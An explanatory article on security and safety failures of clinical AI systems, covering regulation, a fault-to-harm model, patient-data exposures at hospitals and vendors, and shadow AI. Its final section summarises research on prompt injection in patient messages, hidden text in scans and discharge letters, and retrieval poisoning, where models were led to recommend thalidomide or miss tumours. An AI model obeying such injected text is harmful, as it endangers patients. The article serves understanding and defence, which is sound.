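# Security and safety failures of clinical AI systems, and how they are reviewed after an incident

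## What clinical AI systems are and how a fault becomes harm

A clinical AI system is an AI model together with the software, data links and people through which it affects a patient's care. The model may be a simple statistical formula that turns a blood pressure and a smoking history into a percentage, or a large language model, which produces text and underlies chatbots. Hospitals, clinics and patients use these systems to read scans, draft notes, answer questions, estimate risk and, in a few places, renew prescriptions. The systems can fail in the same ways as other software, and also in ways specific to AI. For example, a language model can produce a fluent sentence that is false, and an outsider can sometimes steer it using only text. The definition includes the software, data links and people around the model because whether a failure hurts anyone depends a good deal on them.

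### The main kinds of system

The most familiar kind of clinical AI system is the AI-enabled medical device, such as software that marks suspected lung nodules on CT scans for a radiologist to examine. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices and publishes a list of them, which had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Most of them work on images, and radiology accounted for 78% of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

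Risk scores estimate how likely something is to happen to a patient: a heart attack in the coming years, say, or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the coming hours. Some count as devices and some do not, and the reason lies in a test that US law applies to all software that supports clinical decisions. As FDA explains it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software escapes the definition of a device only if it meets four criteria together:

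1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a single lab result or a practice guideline.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not direct a specific action.
4. It lets that professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

A sepsis or stroke alarm fails this test because it calls for action before anyone has time to check the reasoning. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a score that estimates long-term heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same score is a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Warnings about drug interactions and tools that help assemble discharge papers usually fall outside the definition.

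An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to correct and sign. (The National Health Service in Britain calls this ambient voice technology.) Scribes mostly escape device regulation, though their status is less settled than their wide use suggests. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device applications, asks whether scribes are medical devices and answers "possibly not". A scribe that began to propose diagnoses would be harder to keep outside device regulation.

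Clinicians also use general chat tools, for example when a doctor asks ChatGPT for possible causes of an unusual rash. FDA regulates functions with a medical purpose, not language models as such, so a general assistant not marketed for medicine ordinarily falls outside the device rules, even when a doctor uses it on a ward. It is uncertain how far this holds. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that FDA has acknowledged that some or all of the generative AI functions now used in healthcare may lie outside its focus, but has not named which.

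Patient-facing chatbots answer patients directly, for example by telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department. The law as written is stricter for these chatbots, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals. FDA treats software that gives patients or their carers recommendations about a disease as a device. One of its examples is a calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take. But FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against some lower-risk products, and the agency may never review a chatbot that its maker presents as a source of general information.

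The newest kind is the AI agent, which produces text and also takes actions through tools, such as searching records or sending messages. UpDoc, for example, uses agents to follow up patients between visits, according to MedTech Dive. Whether an agent is a device depends on what it does. In December 2025 FDA cleared a narrow UpDoc function that works under a clinician's supervision. According to Innolitics, a language model handles the conversation, with a fixed protocol underneath. That clearance seems to conflict with The Medical Futurist's statement that no device on the FDA list used generative AI as of September 2026.

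These boundaries may change. In August 2026 FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. It had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). FDA proposes rating each function on two scales: how independently it acts, from offering information to acting alone, and how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low and advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose ranks high, although the software only gives advice in both cases. According to Innolitics, patient-facing functions may rank higher because patients cannot check the output, and an instruction is still an instruction if "talk to your doctor" is added. FDA is also considering whether to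 accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which would leave more faults to be discovered during real care.

### Vulnerabilities, incidents and harm

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit or that could lead to failure, whether or not it has done so. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed, or may have contributed, to harm, a data exposure or a disruption of care. A near miss is a failure that someone catches before it reaches or harms a patient. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) defines harm to include clinical injury and delay, unfair access or treatment, and breaches of privacy or security. It also includes extra burden on staff or services, but only where it makes care worse.

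Vulnerabilities, incidents and injuries require different evidence. A researcher can demonstrate a vulnerability in a laboratory without involving a patient. Establishing an incident requires evidence that an event occurred, though its cause may still be uncertain. To prove that an AI system injured someone, an investigator has to show what happened to the patient and that the system's output contributed to it. Published evidence seldom shows both.

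Security and safety failures overlap. In a security failure, someone gains access or influence they should not have, or data goes where it should not. For example, a vendor might leave recordings of consultations on an open server, which may never affect anyone's treatment. A safety failure endangers patients, whether or not an attacker is involved, as when a sepsis alarm becomes unreliable because the hospital changed its blood tests. An outsider who makes a chatbot recommend a dangerous drug causes both kinds of failure.

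Security specialists divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the medical record of a woman with a severe penicillin allergy, confidentiality means that only people with a proper reason can read it. Integrity means that the allergy entry is correct and that nobody has altered it improperly. Availability means that the emergency team can open the record when she arrives unconscious at night. A clinical AI system can damage any of the three. An AI scribe may send her consultation to a company she has never heard of, or leave the allergy out of the note, and an outage may take away a summary that the night staff depend on. She could lose her privacy or her job if confidentiality fails, and she could die if integrity or availability fails. The allergy can go missing without an attack if the scribe omits it from the draft and a clinician signs the note in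 a hurry.

### From fault to harm in five stages

Sebin and Karaman Sebin trace a path of five stages from a weakness in software to an injury to a person. The first is an upstream vulnerability: unsuitable training data, a badly chosen prediction target, a software change, a shift in the patient population or tampered inputs. Second, the vulnerability shows in the AI's behaviour, perhaps as a wrong classification, an omission or unwarranted confidence. The third stage is the human and workflow response, in which staff accept, question, check or ignore the output. Fourth, that response leads to a decision or an effect on the wider system, such as a prescription, a referral or a longer queue. The fifth stage is harm, if nothing has interrupted the sequence. Real events can skip stages or loop back. They offer the path as a tool for tracing events and do not claim that the AI alone causes the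 outcome.

In an invented case, a doctor sees a 74-year-old man with diabetes and polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory condition that makes the shoulders and hips stiff and painful. She tells him to take 15 mg of the steroid prednisolone a day while an AI scribe records the visit. A week earlier, the vendor had replaced the scribe's speech recognition, and the new version confuses "fifteen" with "fifty" more often than the old one did, especially in a noisy room. The clinic could have found this fault, the upstream vulnerability, by testing the update on a few dozen of its own recordings.

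At the second stage, the draft note reads 50 mg. The software could still help by highlighting every dose and linking it to the moment in the recording when the doctor spoke it, but this product does neither. Doctors prescribe 50 mg of prednisolone for other conditions, so the dose does not look obviously wrong, and the doctor, who is running forty minutes late, signs the note. Her mistake is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The FDA distinguishes two forms of it, following bad advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared, and notes that it gets worse when time is short.

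In the fourth stage, a colleague writes the prescription from the signed note. The pharmacist would probably query the dose if they knew the diagnosis, but they see only the drug and the number. The patient heard "fifteen" in the consulting room and might notice the different dose on the label, but he assumes that the doctor changed her mind. Three weeks later he is in hospital with dangerously high blood sugar, which steroids can cause.

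If the doctor had corrected the dose before signing, the clinic would have had a near miss. It would have been a useful one, because the same fault may be in every note the scribe has drafted since the update. Because the man was admitted to hospital, it is an incident, but a reviewer would still have to establish whether the wrong dose caused the admission, since people with diabetes fall ill for other reasons. Suppose instead that the speech recognition had worked perfectly, but an attacker had hidden text in a referral letter that made the model change the dose. The fault would have a different origin and need a different repair, but events from the doctor's signature onwards would be the same, and the same checks could prevent the harm.

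Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a control for each stage: sound data, testing on local patients, users with the time and authority to object, enough capacity downstream, and incident reports detailed enough to learn from. They chose their evidence by judgement, without a systematic search, and nobody has yet shown in a prospective study that hospitals adopting the scheme harm fewer patients. Its general premise has support from Ted Baker, who chairs the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which examines patient safety failures in England. In *Building a safer future for patients* (2026), he argues that nobody can understand the risks of AI by examining algorithms in isolation. Investigators will also have to look at how organisations buy and monitor the technology and how automation changes staff behaviour.

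Tracing the path from fault to harm guards against two opposite mistakes. One is to treat every technical failure as an injury. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians had a language model to advise them. Reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits and judged the model's recommendations actively harmful in 115, or 7.8%. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, but the study did not measure how many patients were injured. In 118 visits, the reviewers found that an existing risk to the patient had been fully removed. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse event that the investigators attributed to the system. The trial does not prove that the 67 patients in the earlier study were unharmed, because it enrolled other people and a two-week measure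 of treatment failure could easily miss a rare or slow injury.

Evidence about the end of the path is generally scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device that FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Three had been studied for patient outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. For nearly all the others, public evidence stops at the second or third stage.

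Conversely, a correct output can lead to harm. Suppose a hospital lowers the threshold on a screening tool to find more true cases of eye disease, and every additional referral is justified. If the eye clinic has no spare appointments, the queue lengthens and a patient who was already losing sight waits longer. The tool's measured accuracy would improve, and only someone monitoring waiting times would see the harm, which arises at the fourth stage without any error at the second.

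### Four groups of failure

Failures of clinical AI fall into four groups according to how they begin. In the first, patient data reaches people who should not have it, either through the AI tool or through a company that supplies the tool. This loss of confidentiality can progress from the first stage to the last without affecting any clinical decision.

The second group is manipulated inputs. An attacker alters the input to a working model, either by changing a scan or by prompt injection (text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator did not intend). The damage may be limited to one patient or conversation, but an agent with access to many records can spread it further.

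Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with the examples a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. The model may then misbehave in every hospital that installs it, long after the tampering. Both kinds of manipulation are attacks on integrity.

Failures in the last group happen without an attacker. They include wrong answers, use of a tool for purposes its maker never tested, outages, and drift, which is a change in a model's performance over time as patients, equipment, practice or software change. The invented scribe example belongs in this group. An attack that only knocks a system offline does not fit neatly into any of the four groups, but it affects patients much as any other outage does, and the ward needs the same fallback.

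## Patient data exposed through AI tools and their vendors

Patient data can leave a hospital's control through AI in two main ways. Staff may enter it into a tool the hospital has not approved, or an attacker may break into a company that holds it for the hospital. Treatment carries on as normal, so nobody on the ward is likely to notice. The hospital may find out weeks later, and patients may find out later than the hospital does.

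### Staff uploads to unapproved tools

Hospital staff can expose patient data without any attacker being involved, by uploading it to a public chatbot. For example, a hospital analyst may have a spreadsheet of admissions and want to know how many patients received a certain drug. Her job entitles her to see the data. She finds the hospital's approved AI tool clumsy, so she opens a public chatbot in her browser, perhaps on a personal account, and attaches the file. This sends a copy to the company that runs the chatbot. The hospital's access controls have worked as designed, because they mostly check who opens a record and not what that person does with it next. But the company now holds patient data under terms of use that the analyst clicked to accept, and it may have no contract with the hospital.

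In 2026, an employee of Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI platform that the hospital had not approved. The spreadsheet covered about 3,182 patients treated between May and September, according to WMAR-2 News, a local television station. The exposed details may have included patients' names, dates of admission and treatment, record and account numbers, departments, medications and the names of treating staff. The file held no Social Security numbers or financial account information, according to CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach*.

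The hospital discovered the problem on 21 September. It told the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation that followed and the file from the tool's history, and asked the vendor to delete the data as well. It also retrained staff on which tools they may use. On 22 October, it began mailing letters that offered patients a year of free credit monitoring. This is a standard offer after a data breach, but it fits this one poorly because credit monitoring warns people when someone tries to borrow money in their name and does not address the exposure of a patient's name beside a psychiatric department or an HIV drug.

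Accounts differ on when the upload happened. WMAR-2 News reports that it happened on 21 September, during an internal review, while CBS News reports that an internal review uncovered it. If the review uncovered an earlier upload, the file could have been on the platform for more than a day, but probably no more than three weeks, because it included patients from September.

A similar incident occurred at Loma Linda University Health (2026), an academic medical centre in California. On 25 May, during a research study, someone inadvertently uploaded a file of patient information to an external AI platform. The file may have included record numbers, dates of birth and limited information about orthopaedic care, but it did not contain Social Security numbers, financial or insurance details, or complete treatment records. The centre requested the file's deletion, began reviewing its policies and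 training, and posted a public notice on 27 July, 63 days after the upload. An ethics board had approved the study, but such boards review research plans and do not monitor researchers' use of online tools.

Loma Linda had not disclosed how many people the file covered when The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on health privacy, reported the incident. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces US health privacy law, publishes a list of breaches that affect 500 or more people. Loma Linda does not appear in the reports dated 22 June to 28 August 2026. The file may therefore have covered fewer than 500 people, although the centre could have filed a report outside those dates.

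Both hospitals asked a company to delete the data, but a request does not show that the data is gone. Deleting a conversation from a chatbot's history removes it from the user's view, but the company may still have copies in server logs, backups, records kept for investigating abuse, or conversations set aside for training. A hospital would need the company to confirm which systems it had cleared and when, and whether anyone had used the data before then. Bayview did not name the platform publicly or say whether it had received such confirmation, according to Infobae's *Johns Hopkins Bayview advierte a sus pacientes sobre una filtración de datos* (2026). Even with confirmation, a hospital would have only the company's word, and a hospital without a contract usually has no right to inspect anything.

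If a company has already trained a model on the file, deleting the file does not change the model. The model is unlikely to reproduce one spreadsheet from the enormous amount of text it was trained on, but the hospital has no practical way to check. Deleting the conversation also hinders the hospital's own inquiry unless someone saves a copy first, because the conversation is the best record of what was disclosed.

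Patient data is sometimes exposed without anyone deciding to share it. Mondaq's *AI Scribes And Privacy Risks* describes an incident in which a former doctor's AI notetaker joined and recorded an Ontario hospital's online meeting.

### Breaches at vendors

In the second kind of exposure, the hospital deliberately sends data to a vendor it has chosen. An AI tool that predicts which patients need a bed requires their records, so the hospital supplies them continuously. The vendor also serves other hospitals and may keep all their data in the same systems. An attacker then has to deceive only one of the vendor's employees, often by phishing, which is sending a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Once inside, the attacker looks for files worth copying. The vendor may shut the attacker out within days but can take months to work out whose data was in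 the files.

Xsolis, a Tennessee company, sells AI software for case and utilisation management, the work of judging whether a patient's condition calls for a hospital stay and justifying that stay to the insurer. Its *Website Notice of Data Security Incident* (2026) dates a phishing attack on the company to 20 January 2026 and the discovery of the intruder to 22 January. The intruder acquired files that included, depending on the person, names, addresses, dates of birth, insurance details, Social Security numbers and information about medical treatment.

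Xsolis reported the breach to the US health department (HHS) on 5 June, 134 days after it detected the intruder. The HHS Office for Civil Rights lists 1,396,519 people as affected. Some of the delay was due to the work of going through the files and matching them to patients and hospitals. Still, that is a long time for people whose Social Security numbers may have been stolen. US rules generally allow 60 days from discovery for a notice, though a hospital's 60 days may start only when its vendor tells it about the breach.

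Xsolis described the loss differently in its two public documents. On its website, it wrote that the intruder "acquired" files. In its letter to patients, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), it wrote that some of their information "may have been accessed", which a reader could take to mean that perhaps nothing was taken. The company also said that it had no evidence of misuse, but this is weak reassurance because a company can see little of what a thief does with a copy elsewhere. No public notice has linked the breach to identity theft or injury.

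In the same letter, Xsolis listed "completing the rollout of updated security measures" among the improvements made since the attack. This suggests that the company had begun installing better protection before January and had not finished. A reviewer would want to investigate whether the missing part would have stopped the intruder, since the letter does not settle this.

The patient data that the attackers could see varied between hospitals. Legacy Health told patients in Oregon and Washington that diagnoses, treatment dates and insurance details might be involved, but not Social Security numbers (*Notice of Xsolis Phishing Attack*, 2026). Some affected hospitals had already stopped using Xsolis. Erie County Medical Center in Buffalo, New York, had used the company "in the past", according to its notice, *Xsolis, Inc. Provides Notice of Data Security Incident*, and the stolen data included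 information about people who had come to its emergency department between 2016 and 2020. A patient seen in 2016 could therefore have had personal data stolen from the vendor more than nine years later.

Rochester Regional Health, also in New York, was another former client. Rankiteo's *Xsolis, Inc. and Rochester Regional Health* reports that the services ended in 2021 and that about 18,600 patients were affected. A vendor can have legitimate reasons to keep old records, such as a payment dispute with an insurer or a legal duty to retain them. It may also want them for developing its models, or may never have bothered to delete them. Whatever the reason, attackers can steal the records for as long as the vendor keeps them. A contract can require the vendor to return or destroy the data when the work ends, but someone at the hospital has to check that it did, at a time when the hospital is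 losing interest in the vendor.

Old data also makes it harder to warn people. The Rochester patients received letters that misnamed their hospital and came from a company they had probably never heard of. Many thought the letters were a scam and threw them away, according to Security Magazine's *Error in Breach Notice Leaves Victims Confused, Skeptical* (2026).

Xsolis has not published a list of affected clients. The HIPAA Journal's *Xsolis Data Breach Affects 1.4M Individuals* names nine healthcare organisations in seven states that confirmed they were affected, including the Mayo Clinic and UW Medicine. Vendor concentration means that one deceived employee can expose patients at otherwise unconnected hospitals. The Xsolis breach was not especially large. Between 22 June and 28 August 2026, four other vendors each reported breaches affecting more than a million people to the HHS Office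 for Civil Rights, the largest affecting about 9.5 million.

Keeping everything in-house would not necessarily make hospitals safer. The same list includes dozens of hospitals, clinics and dental practices where attackers got into the organization's own servers or email accounts, and a specialist company may well defend its systems better than a small practice can. Concentrating data with vendors probably leads to fewer but larger breaches. A hospital can limit its share of the damage by sending a vendor only the fields the tool needs and insisting that the vendor delete the data early.

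### How much of this is specific to AI

The Xsolis breach had little to do with AI itself. The company described a phishing attack and stolen files, and its account gave the model no role in either. A billing firm that held the same records could have lost them in the same way. Hacking and other IT incidents accounted for 81% of the large US health data breaches of 2024 and affected about 242 million people, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights. The office's public entries give the type of breach and where the data was, but not whether AI was involved, so nobody can use them to count AI incidents. The Xsolis entry, for example, lists only a hacking incident on a network server.

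Employees have long sent files to personal email accounts or put them on file-sharing sites to get work done. Staff uploads to AI tools also happen outside medicine. Mondaq's *Shadow AI And PII* describes the case of CB Financial Services, a US financial company that disclosed in May 2026 that an unauthorised AI application had exposed customers' information.

People are tempted to share more with a chatbot than with a file-sharing site. A chatbot accepts almost any document and tends to give a better answer when it has more context, so a doctor who wants help with a difficult case has a reason to paste in the whole history. According to Mondaq, the companies behind many public AI tools reserve broad rights to use what people enter for training models and improving products. Unlike an ordinary storage service, which mainly keeps a file for its owner, an AI company may also use the file for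 these purposes, to an extent that depends on the product, the settings and the contract.

In the United States, the privacy law HIPAA requires a hospital to have a business associate agreement with a vendor before the vendor handles patient data for it. The agreement limits what the vendor may do with the data. There is normally no such agreement when a nurse uses a free chatbot on a personal account. An agreement can also be inadequate, for instance because it does not cover training AI models on the data or what happens to the data after the contract ends. A good agreement can reduce how much data there is to steal and specify who must notify whom after a breach, but it does not stop phishing.

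Contracts also protect only the data flows that somebody knows about. Help Net Security's *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (2026) describes a survey of healthcare leaders by Paubox, a company that sells secure email. The survey asked about small programs that staff write with AI coding assistants, for tasks such as moving appointment data between systems. Nearly nine in ten leaders said that security or compliance staff always or usually review such code before it handles patient data, yet seven in ten had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. Both can be true because reviewers see only the code that people submit. Likewise, the check for a business associate agreement happens only if somebody reports the connection.

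Patient data can also leak while such programs are still being built. In the same survey, 93% of respondents said that real patient information reaches the coding assistants at least some of the time while staff build or test their tools. About the same share had trained at least some staff in safe use, so training alone has evidently not been enough. Paubox recommends testing with invented patient data and having the software enforce that rule. The company has an interest in finding a problem, and the survey records leaders' impressions, not counts of breaches, but the advice is sound.

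Doctors in England have adopted AI scribes whose makers had not met NHS requirements. According to Healthcare Management's *Doctors 'using unapproved AI software' to record appointments, investigation reveals*, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer wrote to warn that non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice". Several suppliers had approached NHS organisations directly. A practice using such a product may have a contract and the supplier's assurances, but still be sending recordings of consultations to a company that nobody has properly checked.

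### How common unapproved use is

Estimates of unapproved AI use, usually called "shadow AI", range from about one in six health workers to more than half, mainly because surveys ask about different things. The most direct figure comes from Wolters Kluwer (2026), a publisher of clinical reference tools, which commissioned a survey of 518 people in US hospitals and health systems in December 2025. About 40% had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work. Wolters Kluwer's *How are shadow AI tools used in healthcare?*, which gives the detailed results, reports that 17% had used one. One in ten reported using an unauthorised tool for direct patient care. Half of the respondents were administrators, so the results do not describe clinicians alone. Wolters Kluwer also sells an approved alternative, which it advertises beside the results.

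Higher figures tend to include any use of a general chatbot. Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare* reports a Black Book Market Research survey in which 58% of 136 front-line staff had used generic tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot for work in the previous month. Some of them may have had permission, though many staff would struggle to say whether they do. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll of 355 US healthcare professionals, described in TechTarget's *Survey*, 48% used generative AI every day but only 27% said their organisation had published a policy on it.

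In Britain, too, most GPs in a January 2025 survey reported neither encouragement nor a ban from their employer on using generative AI. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of the 1,005 respondents had used it in their clinical work, up from a fifth a year earlier, and that 71% of those users had used ChatGPT. Only 3% of all respondents said their employer had prohibited such tools, 11% said their employer had encouraged them, and 95% had received no training from their employer. The respondents belonged to an online network for doctors and were not a random sample of British GPs.

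None of these percentages measures how often patient data is exposed. A GP can ask ChatGPT about a drug's side effects without identifying anyone, while one careless upload can expose many patients. Hospitals also appear to be moving staff onto tools they control. TechTarget's *As genAI usage increases, health data exposure concerns rise* reports usage data from the security company Netskope, in which the use of personal AI applications in healthcare fell from 82% to 32% in a year, while the use of tools managed by the organisation rose from 12% to 56%. Over the same period, the share of people who switched between personal and work accounts rose from 5% to 10%. Netskope's data comes from organisations that use its platform, and others may have made less progress.

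Clinicians who use unauthorised AI tools often do so because the approved systems don't meet their needs. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from a survey of 357 Swedish physicians who used AI, collected in the winter of 2023–24. Those who described unauthorised tools mostly meant ChatGPT on their own accounts and devices. They used it for second opinions on rare cases, for paperwork, and to find knowledge that was hard to get through official channels. The study cannot show how common this was, because it included only physicians who already used AI.

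Petersson and colleagues argue against relying on bans alone. Rader and Brownstein (2026) conclude in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* that hospitals must evaluate new tools openly and more quickly. The evidence on bans is limited. In the British survey, GPs whose employers had banned generative AI were more likely to report using it than those whose employers had not. But only 35 doctors reported a ban, and some employers may have imposed one because their staff were already using the tools.

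## Manipulated inputs and poisoned training data

Manipulating a clinical AI system's inputs or poisoning its training data can change patients' treatment, unlike copying patient records from a vendor. Researchers have demonstrated both input manipulation and data poisoning in laboratories. The studies described here are experiments and analyses, and none documents an injured patient.

### Why a language model confuses instructions with data

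Most software keeps commands and data apart. If a patient's surname looks like a database command, a properly built records system still stores it as a surname, because the program never runs the contents of that field as a command. Language models, however, "have no formal way to tell instructions from data" (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026, *What the model knows but does not say*). The operator's standing instructions, the doctor's question and the letter the doctor wants summarised all reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give the operator's part more weight, but the model only tends to do so, and the right text can overcome that tendency.

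Medical text makes the problem harder because it is full of legitimate instructions. A discharge letter may ask the GP to stop one drug, double another and repeat a blood test in a week. A model that summarises the letter has to report these requests without following them itself, and a filter can't simply remove every sentence phrased as a command because that would remove the treatment plan too.

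In direct prompt injection, the user types the manipulative text, as security researchers did when they tested Doctronic, a US telehealth service. Users who do this mostly endanger themselves if the chatbot only gives advice, but the danger to others grows with the chatbot's access. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a poorly secured hospital assistant that a user manipulates into listing the patients with a stigmatised diagnosis.

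In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in a document, image or record that the model will later read for somebody else. A doctor can trigger the attack with a routine request for a summary and may never see the instructions. The attacker needs a way to get a document into the hospital's systems but doesn't need an account on them, and hospitals routinely accept documents from outside.

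| Entry point | Who could put text there | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Referral and discharge letters | Another clinic, or someone who forges or alters a letter | A summary omits a diagnosis or changes a dose |
| Patient portal messages | A patient, or someone with a stolen password | An assistant that sorts messages marks an urgent one as routine |
| Scans and photographs | An outside imaging centre, or anyone who handles the file | A model describes a tumour as healthy tissue |
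| Notes and guidelines that the system retrieves | Anyone who can edit the source | One bad document affects many patients |
| The user's web browser | The maker of a malicious browser extension | The question changes before it reaches the model |

Retrieved documents can carry an attack from one patient to another. Many systems search a collection of notes, guidelines or earlier cases and give the model the closest matches along with the question. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes tests on a healthcare system that looks up stored X-rays similar to the new one. The testers attached misleading text to the stored records. If such an attack works, text in one patient's file can alter or suppress a finding about another patient, such as whether that patient has Covid-19.

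### The South Korean study of medical advice

The most widely reported measurement comes from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. For each of 12 invented patients, they scripted a six-turn conversation in which the patient describes a complaint, answers questions, asks for treatment, receives a recommendation, asks whether it is safe and gets follow-up advice. In half of the conversations, a program added an instruction to the patient's message at the third turn. Some instructions tailored a bad recommendation to the patient's circumstances, and others cited invented studies or guidelines. The researchers ran every scenario three times on each model, for a total of 108 conversations with an injection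 and 108 without.

An attack counted as a success if the model made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn. Attacks succeeded in 102 of the 108 injected conversations (94.4%), while unsafe advice appeared in four of the 108 conversations without an injection. They succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and in 30 of 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku. In 75 conversations, the unsafe advice was still present at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

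Five doctors had sorted the scenarios by how much harm the advice could do. Moderate harm included recommending red ginseng for diabetes, high harm included the opioid oxycodone for a cough, and extremely high harm included thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. All 27 attacks at the moderate level succeeded. The paper reports 42 successes in 45 attacks for high harm and 33 in 36 for extremely high harm, but its table lists four scenarios at the high level and five at the extremely high level, which would make 36 and 45 conversations. The two results were probably swapped, which matters little because both exceed 90%. A bigger problem is that the headline figure counts all successes equally, even though red ginseng alone was the unsafe product in five of the 12 scenarios.

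In October 2025, the researchers also tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, using code that simulated a compromised browser. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. Fifteen attempts at one scenario are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they show that the weakness was not confined to cheap models.

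An attack that succeeds in a simulation is still several steps from harming a patient. The experiment began with the attacker already in control of the patient's messages, so it did not measure how often anyone gains that control. It ended with the model's text, the second of the five stages between a fault and an injury. A pregnant woman who received the advice would still need someone to prescribe and dispense thalidomide, which pharmacies do not sell freely, but she could buy ginseng herself the same day. The study also had no clinician in the conversation, which is realistic for a public chatbot but not for a tool on a ward.

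Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) inaccurately reported unsafe responses in more than 94% of "tested interactions". Half of the tested conversations contained no attack, and almost all of those went well. The AI Incident Database holds a copy of that article, and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry on the same research, *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026). Estimates of harm based on the number of entries in such collections will therefore include some experiments that involved no patients.

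### Instructions hidden in scans and letters

Models that interpret pictures can also read words in them, including words too faint or small for a person to notice. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and slides of tumour tissue. They asked four general-purpose models to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to overlook the tumour. They put the instruction in the accompanying text, the image itself or the preceding image. Across 594 attacks, all four models missed far more tumours than they did without the instruction.

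| Model | Tumours missed without an attack | Tumours missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Low-contrast writing worked about as well as plain writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the two Claude models. The left-hand column of figures also shows that the models missed between a sixth and two-fifths of obvious cancers without any attack, which makes them unfit to read scans alone. These were 2024 models looking at single pictures, and a radiologist who saw the same picture would see the tumour.

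Most of the software that hospitals use for scans, such as a program that only marks lung nodules, does not follow written instructions, so an attacker cannot give it commands by writing on the image. However, an attacker who understands the model can compute changes to the input that are too small for a clinician to notice but still flip the model's answer.

A radiologist can check a description against the scan, but people often ask for a summary of a letter to avoid reading it. Hauke and colleagues tested two attacks on Google's Gemma 3, using 50 real, de-identified discharge letters and 19 medical images. One attack made the model replace the diagnoses with a short, cheerful summary. The other steered its advice on blood pressure treatment towards the drug nifedipine. In the most effective version, the added text imitated the markers used for the operator's instructions, and the model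 recommended nifedipine for all 50 letters, compared with none without an attack.

Two physicians then checked 234 of the answers for signs of manipulation. They flagged almost none of the summaries with missing diagnoses. They did not see the letters, so a doctor who knew the patient would have a better chance of noticing a problem. But a fluent summary gives no sign that a diagnosis is missing, and nifedipine would not look suspicious because it is an ordinary drug for high blood pressure.

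### Tests on a wider range of models

How often an attack works depends heavily on where the attack text enters and what testers count as success. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) measured both effects in 13 publicly downloadable models, several of them trained for medicine. Attacks in the user's question led to severely harmful answers in 64.2% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the model, while attacks in a retrieved document did so in 1.6% to 64.1%. The model with the 1.6% rate, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, gave at least moderately harmful answers in 59.4% of the document attacks.

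The true rates are probably lower than reported. An AI judge scored the answers, and Lee, Jang and Choi counted an answer as harmful whenever the judge's verdict was unreadable, as more than a quarter were. In the document attacks, they also always gave the model the bad document, which a real search might not have retrieved. Training on medical text gave no general protection. Medical models had four of the five highest rates for document attacks.

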